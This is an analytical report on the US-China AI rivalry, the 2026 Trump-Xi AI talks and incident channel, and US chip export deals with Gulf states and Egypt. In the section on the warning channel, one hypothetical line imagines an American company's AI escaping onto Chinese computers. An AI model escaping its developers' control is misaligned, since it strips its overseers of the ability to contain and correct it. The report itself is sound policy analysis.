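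China also presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In July 2025 it launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to USSC's *Intelligent everything*. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the following year's conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing countries, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals could make AI safer and could also win China customers and influence over technical standards.

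Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people linked to the United States. Chinese commentators also use the word "race", though. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators believed Trump wanted to discuss AI with Xi because he feared that China was gaining the upper hand in the "global AI race". Their main evidence was the 28 partnerships, so they seem to have meant the contest for influence, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about superintelligence.

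### What company founders say and spend

Some Chinese founders are much more direct about AGI than the government is. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He said money had never been an obstacle, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's September 2025 conference in Hangzhou that AGI was a starting point and superintelligence was the final goal. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, wants to reach AGI through models that can keep improving themselves without human input.

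In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution treats Liang and Wu as exceptions and says Chinese companies generally talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. But these exceptions matter a lot, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have produced many of China's best models, and a few companies pursuing AGI are enough for a race between companies. Founders do have reasons to exaggerate, though, since an ambitious goal helps attract researchers and investors.

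Alibaba plans to invest roughly $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the average that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million it gave for training V3, covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases.

These figures are better evidence of what the companies can do than of what they want. Alibaba's data centres will serve ordinary cloud customers as well as train models, and a company that wanted AGI would still spend less than Google if it couldn't get enough chips.

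### The military

Much less public evidence exists on what the People's Liberation Army wants from AI. CSET researchers identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among the purchases that Chinese military units and state arms companies disclosed in 2020. The buyers wanted AI for tasks such as steering drones and submarines, analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures and recognising targets.

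This is good evidence that China, like the United States, was competing in military AI, but not that its military was trying to build AGI. Secret contracts would not appear in the records, however. The study predates ChatGPT, so the military's priorities may have changed since.

### Chan's several races

Chan argues that Chinese companies are competing mainly in other ways, by making AI efficient, getting people to adopt it, and building it into physical products.

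Chinese developers use several techniques that reduce the hardware a model needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each piece of text. Sparse attention compares each piece of text with selected parts of a long document instead of all of it. Quantisation stores the model's parameters less precisely, in fewer bits. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, would need about 5.6 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, enough to fill 70 H100 chips, and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, enough to fill about 18.

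Chinese companies encourage adoption by giving away their models, and they charge for services built around them. They are also selling cars with voice assistants, running robotaxis and preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousand. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps to order food or book tickets, but major apps such as WeChat already limit access by phones of this kind.

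Chan gives two reasons for this approach. Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips, so they can't match American data centres. The government also steers them towards applications through AI Plus and has made robots and other "embodied AI" a target of the five-year plan.

Efficiency is the least convincing of the three as a separate race. A developer that wanted AGI and was short of chips would work on these same techniques, and Liang has explained DeepSeek's research on new architectures this way. Chan himself says that Chinese companies are "rushing to build world-class foundation models". His argument is stronger for phones and robots, where Chinese companies are putting money and engineers into products that AGI research does not require.

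The better description is therefore that China is running more races than the United States, not that it has left the race to AGI. The United States is running several too. Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars, as Chan acknowledges, and the Trump administration wants to export American AI.

### Hidden ambition, or too few chips?

Rendall and colleagues think that China is not determined to race to superintelligence because it does not talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as though it were. They also point to the lack of nuclear-style secrecy. Chinese companies publish model weights and technical reports that American competitors can use, which would make little sense near the end of a winner-takes-all race.

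Others think China has the same goal as American companies and is either hiding it or held back by a lack of chips. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, for example, has spoken of an "all-out push to dominate AGI". Liang's complaint about chips supports this view for at least one company. So do chip smuggling and the renting of computing power abroad, which show that Chinese buyers want more than they can get at home. Publishing weights can also be a sensible strategy for a company that is behind, because it attracts developers and gives away little while rivals have better models. The company can stop publishing if it takes the lead. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence.

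China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is a partial test of whether it is racing for the same goal. Brookings reports that the United States agreed to let Chinese companies buy the chip, but Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China and said that Chinese chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong would add about 30% to the computing power that mainland China had at the end of 2025. Beijing would probably have let them in if it expected the next few months to decide which country dominated the world.

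The H200 decision is strong evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence that Beijing doesn't want AGI. Beijing might want it and expect the contest to last many years. If Washington could cut off the chip supply again at any time, giving up some computing power now to build a domestic industry could make sense. The decision also suggests that the government and the companies want different things, since someone shipped the chips to Hong Kong expecting to sell them.

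Each view implies evidence that should change its supporters' minds:

| View | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| China is running several races | Given plenty of chips, Chinese companies put most of them into building AGI | No clear test, because chips are still scarce |
| China is not racing to superintelligence | Nuclear-style secrecy, tight controls on technology, or a national project to build AGI | Draft Chinese export rules would control some AI technology, but many of the best models are still open |
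| China is hiding its ambition | Outside inspectors with good access find no secret project | No inspections |
| China lacks only chips | Beijing turns down useful chips | Beijing limited H200 imports |

The claim that China is secretly pursuing AGI is the hardest to test. If both silence and talk about AGI are treated as evidence for the claim, nothing China says can count against it. But a very large project would need chips, electricity and researchers, and American intelligence agencies could look for all three.

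For now, the evidence supports different answers for China's companies and its government. Several leading companies want AGI and would build larger models if they had more chips. The government wants AI to strengthen the economy and reduce China's dependence on the United States. It has begun to show interest in AGI, but its public plans and chip policy do not look like those of a government rushing to build it.

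### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi also discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They agreed in Beijing in May to start talks between their governments. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. China's Commerce Ministry said the meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

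Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November. The two governments' accounts differ in important ways. The table draws on The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House; AsiaOne, which quotes Bessent; and two reports from China's Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

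| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Warning channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology, September | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

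The American name for the dialogue could mislead people into thinking that the two governments are negotiating over who builds superintelligence. The Korea Times reports that Trump prefers the term "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". His preference is not evidence of China's goals, and the Chinese government did not use the term in its own list of results.

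The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is also vaguer than it first appears. Bessent told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. If an officer launched a drone attack and the drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy his last version but perhaps not his first. It is also unclear whether "involved" means that a person must make the decision or only approve it.

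In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons but is less precise about which decision a human must make.

The summits show that both governments take some dangers of AI seriously, but they are weak evidence about whether China is racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for decades. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding, and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A country that was behind would also have good reason to ask for safety talks, especially if they might slow the leader down.

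### What the two governments did not agree

Neither government announced inspections or any limit on training more powerful models. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help developers find dangers but would not require anyone to delay a model that failed a test.

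The warning channel lacks basic rules. Berkowitz found no explanation of which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to disclose. If an American company's AI escaped onto Chinese computers, for example, it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing how the model worked. Two months after Berkowitz's finding, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. In September the two militaries promised a separate memorandum on crisis communication but gave no timeline beyond "as soon as possible".

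In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also disagreed about international rules, with Xi calling for coordination on safety and Trump opposing global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

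## What Gulf states gave and got for American chips

Since late 2023, the Gulf states have needed American permission to buy the best AI chips, and the UAE has been bargaining over it. The resulting deals help show whether Gulf governments have real leverage over Washington or take what it offers, and whether chips in the Gulf add to the American lead or give China another way to get computing power.

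Most of the bargaining has involved Abu Dhabi's G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so a deal with G42 is close to a deal with the state. G42 is building the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster meant for OpenAI. G42's Saudi counterpart is Humain, a state-backed AI company.

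### G42 leaves Huawei

In late 2023 the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, which effectively stopped shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw*, American officials worried that chips sold to the two Gulf states could end up in China, because both had close ties to Chinese technology firms. Large projects stalled, and Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms with few restrictions on their use. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that such broad controls gave China influence over AI in the Middle East.

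G42, by contrast, removed its Huawei equipment and moved work to Microsoft's Azure cloud. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, under a binding agreement backed by both governments. American pressure over 5G had mostly failed in the region, so withholding chips seems to have worked better on G42 than the think tank's argument suggests.

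It is less clear how far Abu Dhabi as a whole broke with China. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report, cites a 2024 Bloomberg story that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund. The Democrats see this as an attempt to hide G42's ties to China. A milder reading is that G42 separated its data centres from Chinese suppliers while other Emirati investors kept the Chinese shares.

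### The May 2025 plan and the first licences

Biden's AI Diffusion Framework would have capped the number of chips the UAE could import. Trump's officials announced on 13 May 2025 that they would rescind it, and they stopped enforcing it. They have never formally repealed it, according to the law firm Covington's guide to the later rules, *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

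That week the two governments were negotiating a much larger allowance. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The Senate Democrats' report gives the same yearly figures but describes a preliminary agreement lasting five years. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing takes about 500,000 chips, so five years of imports would fill the whole campus. G42's share would fill about 200 megawatts a year.

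In return, the UAE promised to match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States altogether. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says the agreement gives G42 vastly more computing power than Biden's framework would have allowed. But Fortune reported that Representative John Moolenaar, the leading Republican on the House committee on China, wanted "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements.

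The chips were slow to follow. In September 2025 G42 was still negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI about renting space on the campus, and none of them had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). In October the US government approved billions of dollars of chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* quotes a G42 spokesperson defending the company's "gold-standard" precautions to keep chips from being diverted.

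On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute urged it to do so and to set a timetable for deliveries, since chips delayed for months by paperwork lose much of their value when the next generation arrives.

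Saudi Arabia got the same number of chips as the UAE even though it still had Huawei equipment in its 5G network. So Washington did not require a whole country to give up Chinese technology before approving a first order.

### Announced, licensed and installed

The table separates what governments and companies have announced, what the United States has allowed, and what is in place, because reports about Gulf AI often quote the five-gigawatt figure as if the computing power already existed.

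| Country | Announced | Licensed | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 gigawatts, or about 2.5 million chips | 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025 (about 70 megawatts), plus an undisclosed number for American companies; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | A first batch at G42 by August 2026; first 200 megawatts still expected in October 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.6 gigawatts within a decade | 35,000 chips for Humain (about 70 megawatts) | Unclear |

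By the Middle East Institute's rough rate for converting between chips and megawatts, G42's November 2025 licence covered enough chips for 1.4% of the planned campus, or about a third of its first 200 megawatts. American companies' chips would have to fill most of the rest.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring those 200 megawatts online. By late October the company still said it expected them that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In August, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that only a first batch of chips had reached G42. They expect companies to be slow to build in the region while the war with Iran continues, and they doubt that G42 has the staff and experience to match the big American cloud companies.

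The UAE's approved buyers can now import far more chips than their buildings can hold, so permission is no longer the country's main constraint.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that only recipients the department has approved by name can now buy advanced chips without a licence. Many reports wrongly said that the exemption covered the whole country.

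American export rules sort countries into groups. The UAE had been in D:4, a group based on concerns about missile technology, and the chip controls applied to every country in it. The Commerce Department moved the UAE to A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment, which includes India, South Korea and many European states. That move alone would have freed almost every buyer in the UAE from the chip controls, so the department kept the licence requirement for the UAE. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the text of the Biden framework, which it had stopped enforcing elsewhere. It then exempted a short list of buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, contains the list.

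| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Abu Dhabi's MGX | Licence needed, but Commerce intends to review applications favourably |
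| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed, unless Commerce adds them to the list |

To keep their exemption after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply again. It is unclear how American they would have to be. In September 2026, G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarises. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 already had American shareholders, including Microsoft, but the exemption apparently requires something closer to American control.

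The UAE also got easier access to American military equipment, commercial satellites, and technology for oil production and nuclear power. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the same reason, citing the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its reaffirmed promise of matching investment.

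Leber and colleagues think Washington got too little for this favour. They found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia, and they call the result "a remarkable victory" for the UAE. TNW describes G42 as making one concession after another for permissions that soon expire. Each description is accurate for a different period. G42 made its largest concessions on China in 2024, and the UAE's contribution in 2026 was mainly military and diplomatic. Leber and colleagues do mention a reported promise that American investors would own most of G42, which would be a large concession if G42 kept it.

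The Senate Democrats suspect another motive. They write that four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. They list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion at a congressional hearing in February 2026, saying that the United States wanted to export AI chips, so the UAE had received nothing it wouldn't have received anyway.

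TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. The order of events can't show that the investment influenced the decisions. Humain received an identical allocation in November 2025, which gives some support to Helberg's explanation of that decision, but the July 2026 rule applied only to the UAE.

### How China could get access

The two main ways to divert chips are to ship them on to China and to let an excluded user run programs on them over the internet. A spy could also steal a model's weights from a Gulf data centre.

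Physical diversion is easier to detect in a large data centre, where an inspector can count the servers. The greater risk is usually a small or obscure buyer. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese customers evade the controls. Although the case concerns Southeast Asia, it shows why a shipping address is a poor guide to who will use the chips. In May 2026 the department confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

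Remote use is harder to police because no chips cross a border. G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a controlled system for handling American chips. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that the company had also agreed to a "common operating picture", which would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters to break export rules. The plan may have been less settled than he implied. After a meeting on 26 March, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

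The July rule weakened some of these protections. Earlier licences had limited Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres, but Leber and colleagues point out that those limits ended when the approved buyers stopped needing licences. They also think the US government is now less able to see how well Gulf data centres protect model weights. Commerce expects the rule to save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so removing the need for even a few can remove a lot of oversight.

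Some controls remain. Every end user must be on the approved list, and Covington stresses that chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters still need a licence. Sellers also need one if they know the chips will train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. These rules would not obviously stop a Chinese company from renting G42's chips to train an ordinary chatbot, unless Commerce treated a remote customer as an end user. Commerce's further restrictions in November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may close part of this gap.

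Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees with the critics and has called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a fair point that many reports exaggerated how much the rule had eased restrictions, but that doesn't answer the concern about remote access.

In the most serious published allegation against G42, the Senate Democrats write that American intelligence officials reportedly caught the company providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. They cite an October 2025 Financial Times article whose headline attributes the claim to "Biden spies" and refers to "UAE technology", so the origin of the technology is unclear. The Democrats' report does not show that G42 passed Nvidia's AI chips to China. Helberg testified that, to the best of his knowledge after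 thorough checks, the company had cut its Chinese ties.

The published evidence raises doubts about G42's past conduct, but it does not document a leak of AI chips from the Gulf on a scale close to that of the suspected smuggling through Malaysia. But a successful scheme would be hard for outsiders to detect, particularly if it used remote access.

### Whether Gulf chips add to the American lead

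The Middle East Institute argues that Gulf data centres extend American capacity, and the quantities in the May 2025 plan allow a rough estimate of by how much.

Suppose that each year's 500,000 chips were divided as planned, with 400,000 for American companies and 100,000 for G42, and that a lack of electricity would have kept all of them out of American data centres. The United States hosts about seven times as much computing power as China. That ratio would stay the same if China gained one chip for every seven that the American companies added, or about 57,000 a year, which is more than half of G42's share. If fewer chips than that leaked to China, the ratio would still rise in the United States' favour.

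If the American companies could have installed their 400,000 chips at home, any Chinese access would be a loss with no offsetting gain. This case is the more realistic one for now, because chips were in short supply in 2026.

The four-to-one split may not last either. The July rule sets no quota for G42, and Leber and colleagues write that companies like it can now buy millions of chips. If G42 bought most of the chips, the benefit to the United States would depend on how many it rented to American developers.

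American policy towards China could easily matter more than leaks from the Gulf. Commerce has relaxed its licence reviews for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, as JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing has so far held back its companies' purchases. But the United States would be guarding carefully against a leak of thousands of chips from the Gulf while offering China far more chips than that. The main justification for doing both is that the GB300s in the Gulf are newer and more powerful than the H200.

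### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to turn its separate deals into a wider arrangement. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, including semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration under this initiative with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

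The signatories declared a "common understanding" of which AI technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection. They also proposed five working groups, on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), so the Gulf governments gave up little by signing it.

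Qatar and the UAE were the only Gulf signatories. Saudi Arabia's absence shows that the Gulf states are still negotiating separately, which lets Washington reward one and make the others wait. Saudi Arabia had already received American chips without signing, and its absence does not prove that it prefers China.

Pax Silica may eventually matter more for monitoring than for diplomacy. Helberg has suggested extending G42's common operating picture to other members, and G42 announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of Pax Silica in February 2026. The Senate Democrats object that a company with G42's history should not help define the standards for its own chip purchases. But a large buyer that wants to keep buying has a strong interest in a system that convinces Washington. The objection would be much weaker if American officials could check G42's records independently.

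### Chinese alternatives in the Gulf

The Gulf states have had only a weak Chinese alternative to use in bargaining for American chips. In 2025 Huawei offered its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but only in the low thousands. It had closed no deals when Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reported the offers. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* adds that Abu Dhabi's AI university showed no interest, while the Saudi government's data and AI authority seemed more receptive. Huawei acknowledged that its chips were at least a generation behind Nvidia's.

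Supply is as much a problem as quality. The Abu Dhabi campus needs about 500,000 Nvidia chips for each gigawatt, and it would need even more of a weaker chip. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia's output and expects China's own shortage to get worse. Huawei would have to turn away Chinese customers to fill a large Gulf order.

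The alternatives to Nvidia that G42 considered in 2025 were AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, all American companies. Buying from them could get G42 a better price without making it less dependent on US export policy.

Chinese companies offer much better alternatives in the other layers of AI. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and Alibaba sells cloud services there through a joint venture with Saudi Telecom. Abu Dhabi's K2 Think model is built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to a headline beside Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). MiniMax was one of the six companies that American agencies accused of improper distillation that month. The Saudis evidently did not expect to lose their American chips by working with MiniMax.

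Gulf investors are also investing in France. MGX has put money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Arabia's oil company, Aramco, has invested in the quantum-computing firm Pasqal. Leber and colleagues see this as an attempt to keep options outside both the American and Chinese systems. These investments give the Gulf a choice of models and places to build, but they do little to replace American chips.

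### Egypt's tender

Chinese chips may be a more realistic alternative for Egypt than for the Gulf states, though Egypt has far less money. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. It offered 1,408 of its top Ascend 950-series chips for training AI and another 600 chips, with construction to take 12 months, according to TNW's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*.

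theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* reports that the bidder's 102-page proposal covered military, surveillance and public-sector uses. Bloomberg revealed the bid on 26 August, the same day Beijing announced that Xi Jinping would visit Cairo. Xi arrived on 1 September, and the two governments prepared to sign agreements on AI and technology transfer.

The US State Department tried to organise an offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to compete with Huawei's in Egypt. At that point the American side had only contacted companies, although theCUBE Research calls Egypt the first country to receive bids from both superpowers. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia and AMD had not responded. In late August Egypt had not said whether it had accepted Huawei's offer, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips*.

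Huawei could compete because the total was only 2,008 chips. G42's licence in November 2025 was for about 17 times as many, each probably more powerful. Huawei can spare a couple of thousand chips for a politically useful customer, but it could not equip a campus of several gigawatts. A country with modest plans can therefore use one supplier's offer to get better terms from the other more easily than a country that wants to become a world centre of computing.

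The US also reacted quickly to the tender, which suggests that a credible Chinese bid gets Washington's attention. But that attention doesn't guarantee a contract, because the State Department can't order Nvidia or Microsoft to match Huawei's price, and Egypt can't offer them the investment that the UAE can. If Egypt chooses Huawei, it will depend on Chinese engineers and software for systems its military uses.

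### China's draft export controls

Buying from Chinese suppliers may soon involve licence conditions too. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

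The effect on a Gulf government depends on how it uses Chinese AI. A ministry could keep running an open version of Qwen that it had already downloaded, but it might need Beijing's permission to have a Chinese company install a restricted closed model on its servers. It could still use the closed model over the internet, but its questions would then leave the country, which sovereign AI is supposed to avoid.

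Most AI technology would stay freely exportable under the draft, according to China's Commerce Ministry, so China's terms would still be less restrictive than America's. But the draft weakens the common argument that Chinese technology comes without political conditions. A Gulf state that hedges by buying American chips and Chinese models could need licences from both governments.

### How much bargaining power the record shows

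In less than three years the UAE went from being effectively barred from Nvidia's best chips to having a list of buyers who need no licence. It must have had some leverage to get that far, but Gulf money and cheap energy were already there in 2023 and did not prevent the original restrictions. The terms improved after G42 left Huawei, after a president who wanted to export chips took office, and after the UAE helped the United States in a war.

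This suggests that the UAE's strongest bargaining assets lay partly outside AI. Sheikh Tahnoon could approach the White House during the war because Washington needed Emirati help against Iran. This leverage can be very effective, but it depends on events the UAE does not control and may not survive a change of president. Leber and colleagues warn that the July decision could be vulnerable to such a change.

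The threat of turning to China probably helped too, even though Huawei had little to offer. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Trump administration was concerned about losing ground to Beijing in the Gulf. American officials had to consider what Chinese companies might supply in five years, not only what they could ship at the time. But G42 weakened that threat when it removed its Huawei equipment. It now has more access to American chips and would find it harder to switch away from them.

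Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese ties than the UAE and still received as large a chip allocation as G42 in 2025, though not the privileges the UAE got later. If it gets those without dropping its Chinese suppliers, the UAE will have conceded more than it needed to. G42's exemption runs out on 6 April 2027. If G42 keeps buying chips after that under Emirati control, it has leverage over Washington. If it has to sell a majority stake to American investors, the UAE will have secured its chip supply by giving up control of the company that was meant to make its AI sovereign.
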